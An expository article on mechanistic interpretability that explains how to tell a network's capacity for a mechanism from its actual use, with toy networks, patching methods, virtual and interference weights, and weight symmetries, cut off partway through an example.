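# Validating Causal Claims About Mechanisms in Neural Networks With Several Interpretability Methods

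## What does it mean to say that a network uses a mechanism?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. They usually produce mechanism claims, which are claims that specific internal parts of a network produce a behaviour by carrying out a specific computation. For example, given the words "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave the milk to", a language model will normally continue with "Mary". Researchers have identified a group of the model's parts that they argue find the name that occurs only once and copy it to the end.

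The claim that a network uses a mechanism has two parts, capacity and use, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. A network has the capacity for a computation if its weights would produce that computation given the right internal signals. It uses the computation if its output on a stated set of inputs depends on it when the network runs normally. Researchers can investigate either part by reading the weights, recording the network's internal activity as it runs, or changing something inside the network and observing the output.

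### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, which vary with the input. The network computes them in layers, each of which takes activations from earlier layers and produces new ones.

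Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared channel: the token's initial vector goes in first, then each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Because these outputs are added together, a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 20, and a researcher can subtract one component's output to see what the later layers do without it.

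Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens, and it has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. If X holds the stream with one row per token, and d_k is the length of a key vector, the head adds

softmax( (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ / √d_k ) · XW_V · W_O

The softmax factor is a table of proportions, computed by comparing each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to. These proportions determine how much information moves to the token from each position, and the value and output matrices determine what that information is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the query and key matrices as one unit, which selects a source position, and the value and output matrices as another, which reads content from that position and writes it into the residual stream.

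The other kind of component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because each layer represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore also work with learned features, which most often come from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

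A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a computation. They test the claim by intervening on the network as it runs. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. In activation patching, they copy a component's activation from one run into another and measure the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from "The Louvre is in", inserts one of them into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the output moves towards "Paris". If it does, the patched component carries information about the landmark. Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian would instead locate the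 components that track the prompt's language.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a paper reports that layer 12 of a language model computes the sentiment of a text, meaning whether the text is favourable or hostile. A reader could interpret this claim in at least four ways.

The weakest reading is that an outside observer can decode sentiment from layer 12. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from recorded activations. A high score shows that the activations and the property are associated, but not whether any later layer uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the property mattered for behaviour.

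A claim of capacity is a claim that the weights would turn what arrives at layer 12 into a sentiment judgement, given suitable signals. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a definition that helps make this precise. It treats a network as a set of variables with a fixed rule for computing each. One variable is a parent of another if, for some setting of all the remaining variables, changing the first changes the second. No actual input has to produce that setting. Capacity for a stated computation requires more than one such link, but it is conditional in the same way.

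Capacity depends on the machinery that the network itself has downstream, whereas what neuroscientists call a usable format is relative to a decoder that the researcher has in mind. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates the information a state carries from its relevance to a goal, its format and its actual use. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear decoder cannot extract it. Capacity and usable format both belong to what Baker and colleagues call "how possibly" explanations, and a "how actually" explanation requires evidence of actual use.

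The remaining two readings concern what happens when the network runs. One is that the output depends on layer 12, so disturbing the layer changes the answer. The other is that layer 12 performs the stated role of working out sentiment, rather than doing something else the answer also needs. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its immediate effect on song doesn't reliably show what the region does.

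A similar ambiguity arises inside transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast a component A that affects an output through component B with one that affects the output directly while B boosts or cancels the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, even though B plays a different role in each. To distinguish them, researchers need path patching, which lets the change in A reach only one chosen target. A network uses a mechanism, as defined above, only if the output depends on both the component and the computation named in the claim.

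### A route that never opens

Two artificial networks, small enough to check by hand, show how these claims separate. The first computes

y = B(x) + g·A(x), with A(x) = B(x) = x1·x2

where each input is 0 or 1 and g is an internal gate. On all the data, g = 0. Take the input x1 = x2 = 1. Both A and B equal 1, the gate multiplies A by zero, and the output is 1.

A researcher who reads the weights will find route A, including the connections that form the product and a path from A through the gate to the output. The researcher can correctly infer that the network could compute x1·x2 this way. In the terms of Geiger and colleagues, A is a parent of y, since changing A changes y when g = 1. Recording activations would appear to strengthen the case for route A, because A equals x1·x2 on every input and a probe would decode the product from it without error.

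Yet ablating A changes nothing on any input in the data. If the researcher forces g to 1, the output rises from 1 to 2, which confirms that the route can work when the gate is open. But this isn't evidence that the network uses the route, because no input in the data opens the gate.

The ablation, by contrast, shows that the output does not depend on A over these inputs, but it does not show what the weights could do with the gate open. Suppose the gate copies a third input, g = x3, and x3 is 0 throughout the data. Then "the network uses route A" is false for the data but true for inputs with x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, where the output is 2, even though the weights are the same. A claim that a network uses a mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

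For real models, the same restriction applies to every patching result. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching is evidence only about behaviour on the chosen distribution of prompts. Even on those prompts, it detects only what differs between the two runs. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's finds the components that handle the person, but misses any that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both prompts.

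The inputs also limit what we can conclude about B's role. Ablating B changes the output from 1 to 0, so the output depends on B. But when the inputs are only 0 and 1, x1·x2 always equals the smaller of x1 and x2, so no ablation on this data could establish that B multiplies. Inputs of 2 and 3 would distinguish the two operations, since multiplying gives 6 and taking the minimum gives 2.

### Two routes that hide each other

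The second network computes y = max(A(x), B(x)), with A and B as before. On the input x1 = x2 = 1, ablating either A or B alone leaves the output at 1, because the other still equals 1. Ablating both changes the output to 0.

Researchers describe such results in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the circuit carries input-specific information. Here each route is sufficient but neither is necessary, while the pair together is both necessary and sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates the problem to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one cause at a time implies that neither child broke the bottle.

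Ablating A alone thus gives the same null result in both networks, even though A contributes nothing to the output in the gated network and makes a contribution that B duplicates in the other. Patching in the opposite direction distinguishes them. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for copying activations from a corrupted run, where the behaviour is absent, into a clean one, and "denoising" for copying clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising tests which activations are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests which are sufficient to restore it. If the corrupted run uses an input with x1·x2 = 0, then A, B and the output are all 0. Setting A to its clean value of 1 leaves the gated network's output at 0 but changes the two-route network's output to 1.

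| Test | Output of B + g·A | Output of max(A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal run, x1 = x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Force g = 1 | 2 | no gate |
| Corrupted run, restore A | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, restore B | 1 | 1 |

Denoising can also miss components. If the output needs both A and B, as with a logical AND, restoring only one of them does not restore the behaviour, while noising either one breaks it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds this asymmetry into a general account of circuits. Faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test, requires only one branch of each OR-like junction, so a method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit will tend to drop the other branch. In the two-route network, the circuit "A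 alone" reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but Chen and colleagues call such a circuit incomplete because the network also runs perfectly without it.

The two-route network uses the pair of routes, in the sense that its output depends on having at least one of them. Anyone who says the network uses route A has to add that A is one of two sufficient routes. It is less clear how often real models call for this qualification. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, where parallel contributions more often add up, so that each has a measurable effect. Researchers had already found a related case, in which backup components do little until someone ablates the main one, and then take over part of its work.

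### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder with three rungs. The first, association, is about whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, partly because published claims often sound at least one rung higher than their evidence.

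They add two terms from causal inference. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, supposing one could compute it. An intervention class is the set of manipulations that the question is about, such as overwriting a layer's activations, scaling a learned feature or editing weights. A common estimand in patching work is the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write as

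m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here m is a measure of the output on input x, z is the component, z1 is its natural value, z2 is the replacement value, and "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. Setting z2 to zero, an average, or a value from another prompt defines a different quantity in each case, and these quantities may differ in value.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example. A chat model declines some requests (y = 1) and complies with others (y = 0), and h is the model's representation at one layer.

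On the rung of association, a researcher tests whether h predicts refusal, meaning whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the decision to refuse, so that h predicts refusal without contributing to it.

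To test for a causal effect, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the baseline. If they differ, the researcher can say that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. This result doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

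A counterfactual question starts from something that has already happened. For example, after a particular jailbreak succeeds, we can ask what change to h would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that single pass through the network. Extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables interact.

Decodability is on the lowest rung of the ladder and dependence is on the middle one. Capacity has no rung of its own, which helps explain why it causes confusion. Forcing g to 1 in the gated network is an intervention that changes the output, so by the ladder's definitions it counts as middle-rung evidence. But the data never produce this gate value, so the result supports only a claim about capacity. Ablating A on the data is also an intervention, but it has a different estimand, and the measured effect is zero. Two researchers could run these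 two tests, both report that they "intervened on route A", and disagree about whether the route matters.

Researchers disagree about how hard the counterfactual rung is to reach. Mueller wrote that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the entire computation. Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They count necessity for a specific input among these claims and say that ordinary patching lacks the structural model needed to establish it. The two positions are closer than they look. For a fixed prompt, a network's computation up to its output scores is normally deterministic, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed gives exactly the scores the network would have produced with that change. For example, on the input x1 = x2 = 1, the two-route network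 would certainly still have returned 1 if A had been 0.

Causal claims become harder to test when they concern generated text or a concept. A language model usually draws each token at random according to its scores, so if a researcher edits the model and samples again, some of the change in wording comes from the new draw rather than the edit. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) address this by modeling each draw as adding a random number to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. They infer noise values consistent with the original text, then rerun the edited model with the same noise. With this method, they found that edits aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions. The method depends on an assumption about how the noise enters, since two causal models can agree on every intervention and still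 give different counterfactuals.

Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to test because researchers can only change activations. For example, "Had the model judged this request harmful, it would have refused" describes a change in a judgement. Many different edits to h might count as that change, and they may produce different outputs. To choose among them, a researcher already needs an account of which internal variable represents the judgement and what else should stay fixed when it changes.

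## What can be learned from the weights alone?

A trained network's weights are the same for every input, so reading them can reveal connections that exist in every context. This makes them a natural place to look for evidence of what the network can do, but they are a weaker guide to what it actually does, because a network can contain strong connections that rarely affect its output.

### Multiplying weights together

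Most components of a transformer have no weights directly between them and interact only through the residual stream. Writing to the stream and reading from it are both matrix multiplications, so researchers can multiply together the matrix with which one layer writes and the matrix with which a later layer reads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the entries of the product virtual weights. They give the net linear effect of the earlier layer on the later one, even if many other layers lie between them.

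The calculation is easiest to follow for learned features. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer that maps the layer's input to its output through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector d, which determines what it writes. An early feature with activation a adds a·d to the stream. A later feature takes the dot product of its own encoder vector with the stream, so the early feature contributes

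a × (d · e)

to the later one's input. The activation a depends on the text, but the virtual weight d · e does not. If d = (1, 2) and e = (3, 1), the virtual weight is 5, and an early feature with activation 2 adds 10 to the later feature's input in any text whatsoever (apart from a rescaling that most transformers apply before each layer).

A virtual weight is therefore conditional in the same way as a capacity claim. It gives the effect of the early feature if that feature is active, but not whether any text activates it. It also does not determine whether the later feature will fire, since that feature has other inputs and a threshold to pass. To show that a network has the capacity for a whole computation, a researcher needs a chain of these links and an account of the nonlinear steps between them.

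### Reading what an attention head does

Researchers can also express an attention head's weights in terms of words. Let E be the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, and U the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The product

M = E · W_V · W_O · U

has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t shows how much the head raises the score of t when it attends to s.

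Elhage and colleagues read such tables for small transformers without MLPs. They found that most heads copied, meaning attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. They also found a kind of error that arises because separate weights determine which tokens a head attends to and which tokens it makes more likely. A single head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A researcher can derive this from the weights without any text containing those phrases.

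Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the idea to six larger language models. For a relation such as country to capital, they collected pairs like France and Paris, and scored each head by how often M placed the second word among the top-scoring tokens for the first. They then ran the models and calculated the same score from each head's recorded output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two country-to-capital scores had a correlation of 0.85 across heads. In one model, ablating the heads they had picked from the weights cut accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while ablating random heads left it at 0.95.

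This is good evidence that the model used these heads to name capitals, but it comes from the ablation. The researchers used the weights to choose which heads to ablate. For other relations, the weights were a poorer guide. The correlation for a word's last letter was 0.67 when the researchers forced each head to attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. Ablating the heads for comparative adjectives also lowered accuracy on control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63, so the model evidently used those heads for other tasks too.

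Weights can also show which heads communicate. *Talking Heads* (2024) decomposed the weight matrices of heads in different layers and recovered interactions that earlier work had found by other means. Editing the model based on this communication mechanism often improved its recall of items from a list by more than 20%.

### Why a large weight may do nothing

Virtual weights are hard to read mainly because networks represent more features than their residual streams have dimensions. They do this by giving features overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the overlap creates connections that serve no purpose.

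Suppose a network has to pass three features, A, B and C, through a stream with only two dimensions, and each feature should affect only its own output. The best it can do is to represent the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is then 1, but the weight to each of the other outputs is −0.5, the dot product of two of these vectors.

If only A is active, with value 1, the three outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0, so the unwanted weights have no effect even though they are half as large as the wanted ones. If A and B are both active, the unwanted weights make each reduce the other, and the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. How much this error matters depends on how often A and B occur together, which nobody can tell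 from the weights.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic call these connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in small artificial networks, including one that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained this network twice from different random starting points, the wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. In a more complicated network, wanted and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues described the note as preliminary and asked readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

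They also offered two definitions of interference. One compares the network's virtual weights with those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. The other depends on whether ablating a weight makes the network's predictions worse. Later work mostly takes the second approach. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, introduced a learned method for ranking weights by importance. On a toy model of this kind, keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower error than keeping them all.

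### A small language model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) were the first to measure the harm done by a specific interference weight in a trained language model. They studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights.

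The number of weights grows a hundredfold because every pair of endpoints has its own virtual weight. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct virtual weights from a current token to a possible next token. These are computed from only about 2.1 million trained numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices, so they can't vary independently, and interference is hard to avoid.

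In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the next token with the largest direct weight from "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. To find out what such weights do, Turner and colleagues gave them two scores.

The first score, effectiveness, estimates how far the model's output probabilities would move if one removed the weight:

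effectiveness = ½ · E[ aᵀFa ], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p is the model's probability for each next token, and E is an average over a large body of text. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. For a weight w that leads directly to a single next token j, the formula becomes

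½ · w² · E[ s² · p_j(1 − p_j) ]

where s is the activation at the weight's source. The size of the weight matters, but so do how often the source is active and how plausible token j is at those moments.

Suppose two weights start from a token that makes up one in a thousand tokens of text. One has size 3 and points to a next token that the model gives a probability of one in a million. The other has size 1 and points to a next token that the model gives a probability of 0.2. The first scores about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the second 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the smaller weight is nearly 18,000 times as effective.

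The second score, helpfulness, is the average change in the model's loss when researchers ablate the weight. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A weight is helpful if ablating it raises the loss and harmful if ablating it lowers the loss.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths suppress "utions". It is also harmful, because "utions" is never the correct token after "IN". Ablating the weight makes "utions" slightly less likely and every other token slightly more likely, which always improves the prediction. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top few and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

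The size of a weight can be informative. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and went to the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters. Ranking weights by effectiveness doesn't remove all interference. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, it moved irrelevant Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

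A third feature shows that direct weights can mislead a reader when the effects of two paths cancel. The feature fires on newlines in blocks of computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the newline token is small. Recorded activations showed that position also reaches the feature through attention, and that the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. Attention to code-like tokens earlier in the text drives the feature, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens prevent it from firing in the wrong places.

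### How much of the model is interference?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Both increases are small for a model with a loss of 3.38, given that guessing uniformly among its 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss far more.

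Most virtual weights in this model are therefore nearly irrelevant on ordinary text, even when removed together. Removing them together gives stronger evidence than a low score for each weight separately, because a weight may have a backup, as in the two-route network.

The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Even counting only those whose helpfulness was statistically clear left tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model. Keeping 90% of the sample's total helpfulness would require only 2.43% of the weights, but that is roughly 8 million across the model, which is more than the number of parameters in the original network.

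Turner and colleagues suspect that a better score would not help much, and that the problem comes from describing the model through these particular tokens and features. The same network may look dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another. This is one reason to develop methods that divide up the parameters themselves, such as the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026).

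### What turns a weight into evidence of use

Researchers can't calculate effectiveness or helpfulness from the weights alone. Effectiveness depends on recorded activations and output probabilities, which Turner and colleagues averaged over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness depends on an ablation and on knowing the correct next token. Estimating helpfulness also takes a lot of data, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their sample.

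The two scores also measure different things. A harmful weight can be in use in the sense defined above, because the output can depend on it as much as on a helpful one. Effectiveness is therefore the closer measure of use. Helpfulness bears on whether a connection is part of something the model learned or a side effect of limited space.

To ablate a single virtual weight, researchers use an expanded version of the network, which computes the same outputs but lets them change each connection separately. They couldn't make this edit in the original model, where changing one number in the embedding matrix would alter thousands of virtual weights at once.

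### Comparing weights with particular inputs

Measuring the helpfulness of every virtual weight takes too much compute in larger models. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried a check that takes less compute in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it. It first looks for tokens and earlier features whose virtual weights to the feature are unusually large. Although WeightLens is designed to work from weights, its final step tests activations by running the model on each candidate token by itself and keeping only the tokens that activate the feature.

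A feature in layer 20 of Gemma shows why the test is needed. The feature fires on variants of the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its weights with a graph of the contributions to it on the prompt "The team completed all", and found two strong connections from earlier features in both. One was from a layer 18 feature that also responds to "all". It contributed 8.03 on this prompt, almost as much as the 8.91 that came directly from the word.

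So the large weights between features matched connections in the graph, but the large weights from tokens were misleading. Because the graph includes the activations, the match is evidence that these connections can operate and that they were active on this prompt. The authors say they cannot guarantee that the same connections will appear whenever "all" does. The match also doesn't show that the connections affect the output, since it covers only contributions to features.

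In other cases, the check was inconclusive. A layer 3 feature fires on Python code that uses a plotting library, and an earlier feature for words like "plots" connects strongly to it. The connection looks sensible, but the word "plots" alone didn't activate the layer 3 feature. The connection might matter only inside code, or it might be interference. A researcher would have to look at suitable inputs to find out.

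This limits how much of a model the method can describe. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Many of the others depend on context, which a single token doesn't provide.

For such features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens. It starts from inputs that activate a feature, then traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention and which words the feature promotes. One layer 21 feature activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to promote phrases such as "the basis of". A list of the texts that activate it would not show this effect.

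Descriptions from both methods predicted a feature's activation well. But descriptions from all methods, including the older ones used for comparison, did poorly at predicting how the output would change when the feature's activation was changed. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since other features can often make up for a change in one. Whatever the reason, describing what activates a feature was not enough to describe what the model used it for.

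### Explaining one weight at a time

Another option is to train networks whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that the vast majority of their weights are exactly zero. At the same loss, the circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. However, for a given number of parameters, the models become less capable as their weights become sparser.

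*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether one can explain the remaining weights individually. The researchers ablated a weight, found the places in a text corpus where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

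To test a rule, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule is right, this should undo most of the damage:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight ablated everywhere − normal loss)

They also ran the opposite test, in which they kept the weight only where the rule did not apply. They required recovery of at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all positions. They then repeated the test on text that had not been used to write the rule.

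| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The last column matters most because many rules that seemed to work for the dense models failed on further samples. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because switching to a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the order the same.

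Unlike a virtual weight, which specifies what a connection would contribute but not when it matters, these explanations describe when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that the explanations don't show what the weight computes. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers had separate input weights that mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit tokens. This is evidence that the model depends on each of these weights for particular inputs, and it hints at how the neuron works, but it doesn't show what the model does with the number.

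### Inputs that no dataset contains

All these checks tie the reading of weights to a particular body of text, but part of the appeal of reading weights is that it doesn't require one. Elhelo and Geva argue that studying a head only on chosen inputs can miss some of its functions, and that running a model on its whole training set is expensive, or impossible if the data are private. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) makes a similar case for vision models. Its method derives connections between concepts from the fixed weights of transcoders, so researchers don't have to trace them image by image.

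The case is strongest for behaviour that the available data never trigger. In the gated network described earlier, route A has zero effectiveness if the gate stays closed throughout the data. A researcher who filtered the weights by effectiveness would delete the route, and with it the only sign that the network returns 2 when all three inputs are 1.

Interference weights raise the same problem. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An attacker may exploit a connection that is harmless on ordinary text. The authors think researchers concerned with a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend, can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

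Weight reading can also depend on data. The direct weights from tokens to logits come from the network alone, but virtual weights between features depend on a transcoder, which researchers train on recorded activations. Turner and colleagues used about 1.6 billion samples to train theirs. If an internal signal never occurred in those samples, the transcoder probably has no feature for it, so the signal's connections won't appear among the virtual weights.

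Even so, researchers can test a suspicious connection by constructing an input that should activate it, such as x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 in the gated network, and checking whether the output changes as expected from the weights. If they can't find such an input, the connection may still be real, but they have no evidence that the network ever uses it.

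## Which findings depend on how the weights are written down?

Many different sets of weights give a network exactly the same outputs. A researcher may find that one coordinate of an attention head has unusually large weights, or that the head has a large gradient, but someone could rewrite the weights so that the finding disappears and every output stays the same. Such a finding describes one way of writing the network down, and by itself it is not evidence about what the network can compute or does compute.

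### Rewriting a network without changing it

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common network components.

The simplest way to rewrite a network's weights without changing what it computes is to reorder its parts. The neurons in an MLP layer have no natural order, so swapping neurons 5 and 9, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the layer's output. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Attention heads in the same layer can also swap places, because the network adds their outputs together. Reordering matters little for a claim about one network, since a researcher can keep track of the labels. It matters more when comparing two networks, because neuron 5 in one has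 no special relation to neuron 5 in the other.

A second kind is reciprocal rescaling. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its activation by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect. An incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4 then become 5 and 0.4. Their product is still 2, but neither weight's size is meaningful on its own. The same applies to virtual weights between features with a ReLU. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and halving its decoder vector halves every virtual weight leading out of the feature, but the feature's activation doubles, which cancels the change.

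The symmetries depend on the nonlinear function. With tanh, for example, a researcher can flip the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output, but can't rescale them.

### Changing the basis inside an attention head

Attention heads allow a much larger set of changes. A head's table of scores, (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ, equals X · W_Q W_Kᵀ · Xᵀ, so the query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product. Let G be any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as the head has query coordinates. Replace W_Q with W_Q G, and W_K with W_K G⁻ᵀ, where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of G's inverse. The new product is

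(W_Q G)(W_K G⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q G G⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The scores are the same for every pair of tokens, so the head attends to the same places. If the head also adds constant bias terms to its queries and keys, the biases have to change in the same way, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out. The value and output matrices have a similar symmetry. They also act only through their product, so W_V can become W_V G if W_O becomes G⁻¹W_O:

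(W_V G)(G⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O

This is a mathematical reason to treat the four matrices as two units. Some papers list a smaller symmetry for queries and keys. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations and reflections, because it applies the same matrix to both queries and keys. If the keys can be transformed by a different matrix from the queries, any invertible G works.

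Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, shrinks the set of allowed rewrites. It splits a head's query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, and some pairs rotate faster than others. The scores between tokens a distance τ apart depend on W_Q R(τ) W_Kᵀ, where R(τ) contains the rotations for that distance. A rewrite has to preserve this product at every distance, so its matrix G must satisfy G R(τ) G⁻¹ = R(τ) for every τ.

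Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that if all the pairs turn at different speeds, a researcher can still rotate and rescale each pair separately but can no longer mix one pair with another. For a head with 64 query coordinates, this reduces the number of freely adjustable quantities from 4,096 to 64. The rotations apply only to queries and keys, so they don't affect the value-output symmetry.

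### Ablating one coordinate

A head with two query coordinates is enough to show the consequences. Let W_Q be the identity matrix and W_K be diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their product is diag(3, 1).

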